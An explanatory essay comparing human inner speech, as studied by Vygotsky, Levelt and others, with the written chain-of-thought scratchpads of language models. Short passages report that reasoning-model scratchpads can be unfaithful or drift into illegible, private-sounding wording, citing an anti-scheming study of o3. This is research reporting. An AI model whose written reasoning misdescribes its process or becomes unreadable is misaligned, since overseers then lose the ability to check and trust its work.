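# Human inner speech as a model for the written reasoning of language models

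## What inner speech is and what a model's scratchpad is

Inner speech is silent talk to oneself in a learned language. People use it to run through a shopping list, rehearse a difficult phone call or work out whether they can afford a holiday. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do something that looks similar. Before answering a question, they often write out text that goes through the problem step by step, then use it in producing the answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a scratchpad.

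The idea that thinking is a kind of talk goes back at least to Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates describes thinking as "the talk which the soul has with itself" (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1921). The soul asks itself questions and answers them, affirming some things and denying others. When it has decided and no longer doubts, it has an opinion, so Socrates says an opinion is also a kind of statement, made "in silence with oneself". He offers this account as an image and says he does not know it to be true.

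Socrates's account needs both the silent talk and a soul that ends up holding the opinion. He goes on to argue that nobody, sane or insane, has ever seriously told himself that an ox must be a horse. Anyone can recite that sentence, so his claim is plausible only if silent talk commits the person to what he tells himself. A language model's scratchpad clearly contains the talk, with questions and answers, affirmations and denials, and usually a last line that settles the matter. It is harder to say whether anything holds the opinion that the last line expresses.

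Buckner's draft paper on language models, *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, opens with the same passage and separates the two things. He does not think that a language model on its own is the sort of agent that could reason or hold opinions. Such a model will often switch between incompatible positions if a user keeps insisting that it is wrong, though he allows that this fits older systems such as GPT-3 better than recent ones. He proposes instead that a model could serve as the talk inside a larger system that also has memory, perception and goals.

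### Inner speech and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) gives a definition meant to be neutral between theories, on which inner speech is a mental phenomenon that is keyed to a natural language and often available to introspection. An episode of inner speech is keyed to a language if it occurs in that language, as spoken words do, or represents words of that language, as an audio recording does. Natural languages are those that people acquire by learning, including American Sign Language, but not the innate mental code in which some philosophers think all thought takes place. "Available to introspection" means that people have a way of knowing about their own inner speech that nobody else has, and "often" allows for inner speech that goes unnoticed. The definition is broad enough to include picturing a written word, which most people would not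 call inner speech.

*Inner Speech* (Fernyhough, 2026) explains that the experience varies a good deal. Inner speech can have a tone, a pitch and an accent, or hardly any sound. Researchers can study it by giving people a beeper that goes off at random and training them to describe what they were experiencing just before the beep. Some report speaking the words inwardly, with a sense of being their author, and some report listening to them. Fernyhough thinks it likely that some people have no inner speech, although current methods are probably not good enough to identify them.

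Private speech is talking aloud to oneself. Preschool children do it a lot while they struggle with a task, and the psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought it was a stage in the development of inner speech.

Thinking aloud means saying one's thoughts audibly while working on a task. It overlaps with private speech, such as a child's muttering over a puzzle, which is not addressed to anyone else. But adults usually think aloud because psychologists ask them to, so that the psychologists can record the words and study how the person solved the problem. This method, protocol analysis, goes back to work by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Anders Ericsson. Engineers have since used the term differently. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes a voice system with two streams, one that works on the problem in text and one that makes remarks to the listener when the first reaches certain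 milestones. The designers do not intend the remarks to reveal the whole chain of thought, so they would be a poor record of how the system solved the problem.

Inner speech is harder to separate from imagining someone speaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Gregory has compared inner speech to ordinary conversation and imagined speech to acting. An actor reciting a script represents what somebody else might say, and a person imagining speech does the same silently. In inner speech, on this view, people speak for themselves. But some people report inner speech in other people's voices, and perhaps these voices can express opinions that the person does not share. It is then difficult to say how such episodes differ from imagined speech, and philosophers have done little work on the question.

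Gregory, in *Introduction to the Symposium on Inner Speech*, asks the reader to produce Descartes's sentence "I think, therefore I am" silently and then say whether it was true. Most people would say it was. But if inner speech is only an image of how the sentence sounds, the reader hasn't said anything that could be true, because an image of a sound can be accurate or inaccurate but not true or false.

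In *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?* (2024), Mann and Gregory use a definition of inner speech for machines that does not mention sound: "internal representations with linguistic structure, generated by an agent and accessible to it". They looked for it in a close relative of the first ChatGPT by setting tasks that a person would probably do with silent words, such as giving only the last word of an answer. Asked for the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells", a person would silently recite the line as far as "sleigh". The model answered "Bells". It correctly classed "dog" and "log" as a rhyme, but not "wasabi" and the invented word "vitabi". Mann and Gregory judged the evidence mixed at best and continued to think it extremely unlikely that any chatbot has inner speech. They were looking for hidden words behind an immediate reply, whereas a model with a scratchpad writes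 words out as text before it replies.

### How a scratchpad works

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example with a five-token opening, something like "The capital of Germany is". The model should assign the highest probability to "Berlin", a much smaller one to "Bonn" and a smaller one still to "Paris". Models learn to do this by training to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge amount of text (Xiao and Zhu, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

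Between the input and the probabilities there is a great deal of arithmetic. The text passes through many layers of computation, and the result at each position is a long list of numbers, the hidden state. *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (2025) sets out the relation in two lines, here slightly simplified:

*h* = *f*(text so far)

*p*(next token | text so far) = softmax(*hW*)

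Here *h* is the hidden state and *f* stands for the model's layers. *W* is a fixed table of weights that turns the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities.

The simplest rule for choosing the next token is to always take the most probable one. This tends to give repetitive text, so developers often let the program draw at random from the more probable tokens. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the program then adds the chosen token to the text and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. This cycle repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

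A scratchpad is text that the model writes before the answer, using this same loop and no other mechanism. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24. Without a scratchpad, the model has to get from the question to the first digit of the answer in one pass through its layers. With a scratchpad, it may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68. Both numbers are then in the text it reads, so it only has to add them. In the same way, a model could write out the second line of "Jingle Bells" and then copy its last word.

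The equations also show how little passes from one step to the next except through the text. The hidden state depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, which stay the same while it answers. If the program chooses at random between two likely words, this choice can affect later steps only through the word it has added. And the loop only adds. A model can write that an earlier step was a mistake, but it cannot rub the step out, and the mistake remains part of the text from which it computes everything afterwards. (Some researchers use "scratchpad" for a separate store in which a model can revise sentences or diagrams. Buckner describes such a store as working rather like working memory. The more common meaning, and the one that matters here, is the text that a model writes on its way to an answer.)

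### Prompted, trained and summarised scratchpads

At first, people got scratchpads by asking models for them. The paper that made the method popular, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps, in natural language, that lead to the final output. The paper left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical critique of the field's vocabulary, points out that the title leaves out this caution, and that the instruction only tells the model to produce text before the solution.

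More recent systems produce a chain of thought automatically before every response. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the examples of STaR, a research system from 2022, and OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Developers can then evaluate the chains and use the evaluations for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. This training matters for any comparison with human thought. When a model without it writes out its steps on request, it continues the text in the way its training material makes likely, and that material includes many worked solutions by people. Reinforcement learning also favours whatever wording accompanies success, whether or not a person would have put it that way.

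What users of a commercial product call "the model's reasoning" may not be the text that the model read back as it continued. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, states in its developer documentation that the displayed text is a summary, never the raw chain of thought. By default, many of its models return no text at all from this stage, although the customer still pays for it. Someone who runs a model on their own computer, as the publication of DeepSeek-R1's weights allows, can read every token. Chalmers warns that chains of thought are themselves often unfaithful, meaning that they misdescribe the process that led to the answer, and a summary can add further errors.

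### What a person does and what parts of a mind do

Philosophers distinguish between what a person does and what goes on in parts of the person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Keith Frankish that shows the difference. A woman wondering whether to go to a party with colleagues silently asks herself what it will be like. Memories of earlier parties come up without effort, along with a prediction that Henry, who annoys her, will probably be there, and she puts the prediction into words. Part of her mind weighs up an evening with Henry, again without effort, and she tells herself that she can't face it and won't go.

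Wondering and deciding belong to the personal level because she does them herself, and a friend can ask for her reasons. Parts of her mind retrieve the memories and weigh the evening. These processes are subpersonal, and it would make no sense to ask her memory to justify itself. When she draws a conclusion from premises as a whole agent, philosophers call that person-level inference.

Computing a hidden state looks like a subpersonal process, or at least the closest thing to one that a model has. It is much less clear whether a model also has a personal level, at which writing "therefore" in a scratchpad could be something the whole system does for a reason.

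### The candidate comparisons

Inner speech is one candidate for the human counterpart of a model's scratchpad. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the phrase "inner monologue" to the scratchpads of OpenAI's o-series, Google's Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and likens them to the processes that people report when they reflect on their own states. "Inner" here means hidden from the user, whereas the neutral definition of inner speech depends on the speaker having a way of knowing about the words that others lack.

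Chalmers finds the scratchpad at least analogous to thinking aloud, because in both cases the intermediate steps feed back into the reasoning. He reserves the comparison with inner speech for systems such as Quiet-STaR, which use intermediate steps without outputting them.

A scratchpad might also be closer to written working, like the figures a person jots down during long multiplication. Those figures stay on the paper, where anyone can read them, and the person looks back at them instead of holding them in memory.

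It may also be none of these. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* gives some support to this option. It argues that the "reasoning" in chain-of-thought research amounts to text that comes before a solution, and that the claimed improvements in reasoning are better scores on standard tests. The answer could also differ between texts. Inner speech might be a fair comparison for a model's raw scratchpad but a bad one for the summary the user reads.

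## How children's talk becomes silent speech, and whether training does anything similar

Young children talk a lot while they play, and many of their remarks seem to have no audience. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described this habit in the 1920s and called it egocentric speech. His examples, in New Learning Online's *Piaget on the Language and Thought of the Child*, include "I'm drawing a hat" and "I'm doing it better than you". He noticed that a child talks to his neighbours almost constantly but rarely considers things from their point of view.

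Piaget thought that children's talk to themselves was immature communication. Small children have not yet learned to fit what they say to a listener, so they leave out things the listener would need to know. In his view, the talk accompanies what they are doing without affecting it, and it dies away at around seven or eight, as they get better at taking other people into account. Piaget (1962) later gave discussion as an example of this skill, since it depends on seeing the matter as one's partner does, and said that discussion is often useless because people fail to do this.

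Vygotsky (1934), in *Thinking and Speech*, agreed with Piaget about what children do but explained it differently. He thought that children first use speech to deal with other people, then start to use it on themselves, at first aloud and later in silence. Egocentric speech, which psychologists now call private speech, is the middle stage, and it already helps the child to think. Piaget believed that the habit disappears. Vygotsky believed that it continues inaudibly, and compared it to a child who stops counting on his fingers but still counts in his head.

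### Vygotsky's experiments

If private speech helps children to think, they should produce more of it when a task gets difficult. Vygotsky's team tested this by leaving children who were about to draw without paper, or without a pencil of the right colour, and the share of private speech in the children's talk almost doubled. Gregory (2022), in *How not to decide whether inner speech is speech*, retells two of the cases. One child who couldn't find a blue pencil decided aloud to use the red one and wet it, so that it would go dark and look blue, and then did so. A boy of five and a half was drawing a tram when his pencil broke. He muttered "It's broken", picked up some watercolours and painted a broken tram after an accident.

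In both cases the child acts on the new plan only after speaking, so the words don't describe something the child was already doing. But the child may have thought of the plan before speaking and only been announcing it. The increase in talk on difficult tasks doesn't rule this out, because a child with more problems to solve also has more solutions to announce.

Vygotsky put more weight on experiments about listeners. He reasoned that if Piaget was right, children should produce more egocentric speech when they have less contact with others, because nothing then pushes them to make themselves understood. Vygotsky expected them to produce less, because he thought egocentric speech had only half separated from conversation and so should fade when conversation became impossible.

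His team measured the proportion of private speech in an ordinary group and then put the same children among others who were deaf or spoke a different language. In most cases private speech fell to zero, and in the rest it fell by a factor of eight on average. It fell by a factor of six when the team put children with strangers, at a table in the corner, or alone in a room. It fell by a factor of 5.4 when they made it hard to speak audibly, by using a large hall, having an orchestra drown out the voices, or allowing only quiet talk and whispers.

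These effects are large and go against Piaget's prediction as Vygotsky understood it, but they don't establish that the children had been using the missing speech to think. If a child goes quiet among children who can't understand him, his earlier speech may have been meant for his companions.

Vygotsky found that children's private speech is much like ordinary speech at three, but differs most from it at seven, when an outsider can hardly follow it. This change is hard for Piaget to explain. If private speech were only clumsy communication, it should become easier to follow as children get better at communicating.

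### Later tests and Gregory's doubts

Summaries often describe children's speech as moving from social speech to private speech, then whispering, then inner speech. The whispering stage fits the psychologist John B. Watson's view better than Vygotsky's. Watson thought speech gets quieter until it becomes thought. Vygotsky denied that it passes from speech to whisper to silence. He thought the purpose and structure of speech change first, and that it loses its sound because a listener no longer has any use for it.

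Gregory reports a study by Winsler and Naglieri in which people aged 5 to 17 worked on a problem. Whispering and muttering rose from 13.4% among five-year-olds to 28.2% among nine-year-olds, then fell. This fits a gradual move from audible to silent speech, though averages for different ages can't show that any one child whispers on the way to silence.

Hewes and Evans confirmed in 1978 that harder tasks significantly increased the share of egocentric remarks, according to Gaskin's slides, *Egocentric Speech in Children and Machines*. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) reviews many such studies and finds them largely favourable to Vygotsky. Private speech peaks at about five and then declines while signs of inner speech increase. But in a group aged 5 to 17, only the five-year-olds did better when they used more audible speech, although older children went on talking aloud.

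Alderson-Day and Fernyhough also describe an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds sorted objects with or without another person in the room. The children gave more spoken commentary when somebody was there, as Vygotsky would have expected, but their mumbled and unfinished remarks were about as frequent either way. Perhaps "private speech" covers two habits, only one of which still needs an audience. Researchers have also found other uses for private speech, including pretending, practising language and preparing for conversations.

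Some psychologists object that inner speech can't depend on private speech, because children can hold the sounds of words in memory, possibly by 18 months, long before they talk to themselves. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough think this objection doesn't address what Vygotsky wanted to explain, which was how children come to use language to manage their own behaviour. Children may well have the necessary abilities years before they use them in this way.

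Gregory checked the sources that Vygotsky cites and found that they support his claims less than readers might expect. Vygotsky claimed that an adult who solves a problem aloud sounds strikingly like a child talking to himself, citing an experiment by Watson. In the passage he most likely meant, Watson reports only that some adults talk or move their lips while thinking. Vygotsky also claimed that silent older children, when asked, describe thoughts resembling younger children's private speech. The paper he cites for this is barely over a page long and doesn't give the children's ages or mention asking them anything. Vygotsky was dying of tuberculosis as he wrote and had little time for references. Gregory accepts that later research supplies much of the missing support, but doubts whether the theory can explain people who seem to have little or no inner speech.

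Vygotsky claims that inner speech replaces private speech as children grow up and that it remains the same kind of thing. Gregory also objects that the observations, even if sound, support only the first claim. If inner speech is really imagined speech, children would stop talking to themselves and begin to imagine talking, and a psychologist would see exactly what Vygotsky saw. Similarly, when a model stops writing out its steps and still gets the right answer, this doesn't show that whatever replaced the written steps is the same kind of process.

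### Condensation

Vygotsky thought that inner speech, besides being silent, drops whatever the speaker already knows. People waiting for a tram all know what they are waiting for, so the one who sees it says only "It's coming", or just "B" if that is the line. A person talking to himself always knows what he is talking about, so inner speech leaves out the subject and keeps the predicate, the part that says something about the subject.

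The sound of the words can shrink as well. Vygotsky cites research on twelve-year-olds who thought of a French sentence about the beauty of the Swiss mountains as a string of initial letters, along with a vague outline of hills. He compares this to a scene in *Anna Karenina* in which Levin and Kitty, who are in love, write only the first letter of each word and understand each other.

The meaning of words also changes as speech becomes silent. Following the French psychologist Frédéric Paulhan, Vygotsky distinguished a word's meaning, which is fairly stable, from its sense, which is everything the word brings to mind in a particular context. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough give the example of "interview". Its meaning may be an appointment on Thursday, but someone who says it silently may also have in mind worry, hope and the need to prepare. In inner speech, sense predominates over meaning. Words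 can also run together into compounds, and one word can stand for a whole chain of reasoning. Psychologists call the result condensed inner speech, and other people would understand little of it even from a perfect recording.

Much of Vygotsky's account of inner speech is extrapolation. He heard children's private speech become shorter and more fragmentary, and assumed that the trend continued after it became silent. He concluded that inner speech consists entirely of predicates, which is a lot to infer from audible speech. Later studies support his observation that private speech becomes more abbreviated while it is still audible.

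The psychologist Charles Fernyhough has proposed that adults have both a condensed and an expanded form of inner speech. In the expanded form, as Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe it, the words keep much of their sound and people take turns with themselves as if in conversation. People normally use the condensed form and shift to the expanded one under stress or when a task is demanding. The turn-taking comes from childhood. For example, a parent helping with a jigsaw asks where the blue piece might go, and the child tries the corner. Later the child asks the question as well as answering it. In condensed speech, the person holds both points of view at once instead of voicing them in turn.

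In *Is inner speech dialogic?*, Gregory (2017) argues against this kind of theory. Plenty of inner speech, such as a silent "milk, eggs, bread", doesn't sound like dialogue. Fernyhough can reply that inner speech might begin in dialogue but not always keep its form. According to Fernyhough, questionnaires treat condensation and conversational back-and-forth as separate features of inner speech, and people turn silent speech back into audible speech throughout their lives. So the adult form is less of a final stage than Vygotsky's sequence suggests.

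Condensation also makes it hard to say how fast inner speech is. Gaskin quotes Korba's 1990 estimate that inner speech, expanded into its written equivalent, runs at about 4,000 words a minute. Korba timed people while they silently solved verbal problems, then had them spell out in full what they had said to themselves. Korba then divided the number of words in the full version by the time taken to reach the solution.

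Nobody says 67 words a second, even silently. The estimate depends on how thoroughly people spell things out, so a wordy participant will appear to have faster inner speech than a terse one. People may also add steps they only thought of while explaining. The figure is better evidence of how much a person can say about a few seconds of thought than of how many words went through their mind.

### Learning from other people's writing

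Like a child, a language model begins with other people's language. The child starts with conversation and moves towards fragments, but the model starts with writing, which Vygotsky considered the opposite of inner speech. Writing is the fullest form of language because someone writing to an absent reader can't rely on tone of voice or shared surroundings and has to put everything into words. Gaskin makes the related point that adults wrote most of models' training text, which probably contains less babbling and fewer statements of the obvious than a child produces.

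The scratchpad that a model writes on request is arguably more like private speech. Gaskin draws an analogy between the two as ways of directing attention, but does not claim that they are the same process. Each word the model writes changes which earlier words most influence the next one, and Vygotsky thought that naming things gives children similar control over their attention.

Vygotsky's colleague Leontiev had people aged 5 to 27 play a game in which they answered questions without using certain colour words. Some had coloured cards to remind them which words to avoid. The cards helped schoolchildren a lot but made little difference to preschool children or adults. Vygotsky concluded that adults had replaced the cards with reminders of their own. A scratchpad helps a language model as the cards helped schoolchildren, since it stays in view and is outside the model's hidden states. The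 comparison doesn't show whether a model can replace the scratchpad with internal reminders, as adults seem to have done with the cards.

Reinforcement learning might change the language of a model's written reasoning, because it can reward wording that nobody else could read. Vygotsky explained the oddness of private speech in much the same way, saying that it no longer has to make sense to a listener.

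People and models can leave things out for partly the same reasons. A person can drop the subject because it stays in his mind, and a model can drop it because the user's question stays in the text. A word's effect on a model can also vary with context, somewhat as its sense does for a person. But a person brings a lifetime of memories to a word like "interview", whereas any copy of a model given the same text would have exactly the same background.

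### Removing the written steps

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber described a training method that looks like Vygotsky's internalisation. They first trained a model to write out its working in full. They then removed some tokens from the start of the working in the training examples and trained the model again until it adjusted. They repeated this, removing more each time, until the examples contained only questions and answers.

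By the end of training, GPT-2 Small, a very small model even then, could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. Ordinary training on questions and answers did not get beyond four-digit numbers. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved more than half of a standard set of school arithmetic problems, also without written steps.

The result supports the idea that a model can learn to work without external steps by first learning to use them. But the steps disappear in a very different way from condensation. Children drop what is obvious to them and keep what is new, whereas Deng and colleagues deleted steps from the beginning of the calculation on a schedule, so halfway through training only the end of an ordinary calculation remained. Condensed inner speech is still speech, but this process eventually removed all the words of the calculation. The finished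 model does what researchers call latent reasoning, which other methods can also produce.

Gregory's distinction applies here too. The model may have internalised the written steps, or it may have replaced them with some other way of getting the answer. Bai, Pres, Deng and colleagues investigated this in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) by examining the inside of a model that had learned four-digit multiplication in this way. They found that it computed products of pairs of digits, which are the kind of partial results a person would write down. It stored these at earlier positions in the text and retrieved them when needed. Unlike a person working on paper, however, the model represented the digits as combinations of repeating waves.

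Researchers have also taught a model to multiply without written working, by adding a training target that made it keep track of the running sum. In multiplication, written working therefore seems to help mainly by showing the model which quantities to compute. This is more like learning a procedure from a worked example than learning to talk silently. Multiplication is unusually regular, though, so the finding may not carry over to problems that a person would need to talk through.

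### Shorter and stranger scratchpads

Models can also keep their scratchpads but shorten them. In *Chain of Draft* (2025), Xu and colleagues asked models to use at most five words per step. On some tasks the models matched or beat the accuracy of full scratchpads with as little as 7.6% of the tokens. In one example, a boy has 20 lollipops, gives some away and has 12 left. The short scratchpad is little more than an equation and doesn't mention the boy or the lollipops.

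This is the closest match to Vygotsky's dropped subjects. It is less like the other features of condensation, because anyone who has read the question can follow the equation, and the symbols have their ordinary meanings rather than a private sense. The model was also brief because the researchers instructed it to be, not because brevity developed through its own use of language.

Reinforcement learning has produced less tidy changes. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, whose training did not begin with examples of readable reasoning. Its scratchpads were hard to read and mixed languages. When the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that raw scratchpads from OpenAI's o3 used words such as "watchers", "vantage" and "overshadow"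 where ordinary English would not.

These words may have acquired private meanings, but the evidence is mixed. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave readable answers. Anthropic's Claude was an exception. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts, accuracy dropped by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable parts were useful. But when models tried the same question repeatedly, the more readable attempts were no more or less likely to be right, so some of the strange text may be a useless leftover from training.

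Jose also found that scratchpads became less readable on harder questions, whereas on Fernyhough's account people spell things out more fully when a task is difficult. If both findings hold up, the drift in models is unlikely to be condensation in Vygotsky's sense, even where the text looks similar.

Another test would be whether the model can expand what it has written. A person who says "interview" silently can usually explain, if imperfectly, what he was thinking, and Korba's estimate relied on this. A model will readily produce an explanation of an odd passage in its scratchpad, but the explanation would count as expansion only if it matched what the passage did in the original computation. A fluent paraphrase is not enough to show that.

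### What a child has and a model lacks

Vygotsky's sequence begins with another person responding to the child. Wallis (2026) describes a small girl who wakes up and says something like "duck". She may not mean anything by it, but her grandfather assumes that she wants to see the ducks and takes her to the pond. She learns that the noise leads to ducks, and only later that the word refers to them. The paper's title, *LLMs and the ZPD*, refers to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of things that a child can do with help but not yet alone.

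Language models get very little of the help that children get from adults who try to work out what they want. While a model learns to predict text, the training program adjusts its weights according to the word that somebody wrote, and nobody tries to interpret the model's own prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a score, which rates its output but doesn't respond to it as a relative would respond to a child. Users do respond to what a model writes, sometimes patiently, but the model can use their help only while the text remains in its context window.

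Children also think before they can talk. Vygotsky, in *Thinking and Speaking*, cites Köhler's research on apes as evidence that intelligence can develop without any connection to speech. He thought that children likewise start with thought without language and speech without much thought, and that thought and speech later join. A model that learns only from text has no earlier intelligence for language to join.

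Wallis would dispute this. He thinks that completing a sequence is a good model of how animals and infants think, and that language models have yet to learn the kind of thinking that uses symbols to represent things. His evidence includes a simulated robot vacuum cleaner in a maze. It stores sequences of its own behaviour, such as going north, then west, then eating, and chooses its next move by continuing a sequence that ended in food. The simulation shows that completion can guide sensible behaviour without an explicit plan, but not that completing text is the same kind of process. Wallis emphasises that each token in the robot's memory has a direct causal connection to something the robot did, whereas a language model's tokens mostly come from records of what people said.

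The boy with the broken pencil also had something to do apart from talking, and his words changed how he did it. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, tried to build this feature into a machine. Most programs that imitate people learn which action to take in each situation. Theirs, called MIMIC, puts a stage of speech in between:

*p*(action | situation) = ∫ *p*(action | situation, speech) *p*(speech | situation) d(speech)

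In the formula, the program first generates speech suited to the situation, then chooses an action suited to both the speech and the situation. The integral sums over everything the program might have said. Different speech can lead to different actions in the same situation, which is how the designers account for the variety in human behaviour.

During MIMIC's training, a separate model that can interpret images describes what people are doing in recorded demonstrations. MIMIC learns to generate compressed versions of such descriptions from its own recent behaviour, and it keeps each one for a fixed number of steps before producing another. On simulated robot tasks, it behaved more variedly and more like the human demonstrators than earlier methods did, and it scored higher in a cooking game with simulated human partners. A user can also steer it by supplying the inner speech.

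So speech can regulate action in a machine, but MIMIC develops that speech differently than a child does. Its words come from a model that describes what it observes, and the designers choose how strongly to compress them. Trivedi and colleagues say they take inspiration from theories of inner speech but do not claim that their program works like a brain. They also distinguish it from chain-of-thought systems, which they describe as reasoning in a fixed series of steps.

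An ordinary scratchpad comes closer to regulating action when the model can run programs or use a web browser. If the model writes that a file is missing and then searches for it, the scratchpad has affected what the model does. But the search command is also text, whereas the boy could already hold a pencil and draw before he learned to tell himself what to do with it.

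## How inner speech is produced and what it represents

Psychologists usually explain inner speech by starting with ordinary speech and asking how much of the process still happens when someone talks silently. *The ability to speak* (Levelt, 1995) describes ordinary speech as the work of several specialised parts of the mind, each doing a fairly simple job. The model starts with the intention to say something and ends with the movements of the mouth.

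### From a message to a spoken sentence

In Levelt's model, a speaker first prepares a message made of concepts, not yet of words. For the sentence "The boy is chasing the dog," an example used in *Hierarchical Sequencing and Feedforward and Feedback Control Mechanisms in Speech Production*, the message contains the concepts of a boy, a dog and hunting, along with a frame that specifies who is doing what to whom.

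Preparing the message already involves choices. The speaker could have thought of the boy as her nephew, or of the dog as running away. Levelt asked people to describe a pattern lying flat on a table. Some described the final stretch as going "left" because they were following the pattern with their eyes, while others said "right" because they imagined travelling along it. Levelt admits that psychologists understand this stage of speaking less well than the others.

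She then gives the message a grammatical form. For each concept she retrieves a lemma, an entry in her mental dictionary that contains a word's grammar but not its sound. The lemma for "chase", for example, specifies that the verb takes a subject and an object. She puts the words in order, adds "the" and "is", and gives the verb its ending. Levelt thinks this process ignores meaning, which would explain slips that are grammatical but make no sense, such as "Seymour sliced the knife with a salami".

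Next she retrieves the sounds of each word and arranges them in syllables, which don't always line up with the words. In "he passed us", for example, the final sound of "passed" joins "us" to make "tus". Finally, she plans and makes the mouth movements. *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) reports that people produce two or three words a second and can start to name a clear picture within 600 milliseconds.

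Levelt has experimental evidence that finding a word and finding its sound are separate steps. People take about 200 milliseconds longer to name a picture of a moth than a picture of a mouth, because "moth" is a rarer word. To find out which step causes the delay, he and Jescheniak used rare words that sound like common ones, such as "wee" and "we". People produced the rare words as fast as common ones, so the delay must come from retrieving the sound, which the two words share. In inner speech, a person could therefore choose a word without yet having its sound.

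Levelt also thinks that speakers check what they are about to say. *Self-, other-, and joint monitoring using forward models* repeats his example of a speaker describing a route through coloured dots who says "to the ye- to the orange node". On Levelt's account, the speaker noticed the word "yellow" in his plan, understood it as he would understand someone else's word, and saw that it didn't fit. Levelt labels this plan "internal speech" in his diagram of the model. But *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* reports an experiment in which speakers relied heavily on hearing themselves, so the inner check may be unavailable during ordinary speech, or easy to override.

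### Where inner speech stops

This model could produce inner speech by running every stage except the last. The woman would plan the whole sentence, including the movements of her mouth, without making them. Other researchers think that inner speech stops much earlier, when there is a meaning but little grammar or sound. *The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) suggests that each view is right about some inner speech. Under its account, people can interrupt speech at any of several stages, and stopping early produces condensed inner speech.

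People notice themselves making slips when they recite tongue-twisters silently, and these slips provide some evidence about inner speech. Oppenheim and Dell found that silent slips tend to produce real words, so "reef" turns into "leaf" more often than "wreath" turns into "leath". When people speak aloud, they also tend to confuse sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways, so "reef" becomes "leaf" more often than "beef". Oppenheim and Dell didn't find this tendency in silent slips, which suggests that inner speech lacks a detailed plan for the mouth. But Grandchamp and colleagues point out that another team did find it. Both experiments depend on people catching their own silent mistakes, and nobody can check how many they miss.

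Brain scans support the idea that at least some inner speech goes through most of the stages that lead to articulation. When Grandchamp and colleagues asked people to speak silently on purpose, the pattern of brain activity was consistent with speech production up to the planning of movements. When people's minds wandered, left temporal regions were less active, perhaps because their inner speech was more condensed. In *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026), eight people silently repeated syllables, imagining them as soft or loud. The louder the inner speech seemed, the more active their speech motor areas were.

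*Inner Speech and 'Pure' Thought* (Kompa, 2023) proposes a definition that covers both the early and late stopping points. An episode counts as inner speaking if it uses the speech production system at least as far as choosing lemmas, even if it involves no sound and is not conscious. This definition fits condensed inner speech well, but it also counts a good deal of thinking as inner speech, including thinking that the person would not describe as talking.

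### Decoding inner speech from motor cortex

The most direct evidence comes from people with electrodes in their brains. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with four people who could not speak intelligibly, three because of motor neurone disease and one because of a stroke. Each had tiny electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. They tried to say seven short words, and also said them silently, heard them and read them.

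A simple program could often identify the word from the recordings. For one participant, it was right 97.9% of the time when she tried to speak aloud and 72.6% when she imagined saying the word, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The patterns for silent and attempted speech were similar, but weaker for silent speech. A separate signal distinguished trying to speak from speaking silently, even in a man who could move only his eyes.

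Three of the participants then silently spoke whole sentences that the researchers gave them, while a computer decoded the words in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the computer got 14%, 24% and 33% of the words wrong. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which two participants tried, the error rates ranged from 26% to 54%.

The researchers had told these participants to use inner speech, so they also tested whether it occurred without instruction. One participant memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The directions showed up in the activity of a speech area during the wait, presumably because she was silently saying something like "up, right, up". They didn't show up when she had only one arrow to remember or had to copy a drawn line. When two participants counted coloured shapes, the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count progressed.

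Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. When they asked participants to think about something like a favourite film quote, the decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish.

These results are strong evidence that deliberate inner speech can include the sound form of words. They are weaker evidence that this kind of inner speech is speech production stopped just before the mouth moves, because hearing and reading a word produced similar patterns in the same areas. The decoder identifies speech sounds and assembles them into likely words, so its success doesn't show whether the brain activity it reads also carries the words' meaning.

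### Sound, meaning or both

Philosophers disagree about what inner speech represents. If someone silently says "Dogs are mammals", their inner speech might represent the sound of that sentence, a fact about dogs, or both. The linguist Ray Jackendoff gives the first answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people are conscious only of organised sound, while the thought that gives the sound its meaning stays unconscious. He later allowed that people are also conscious of a feeling that the sounds mean something.

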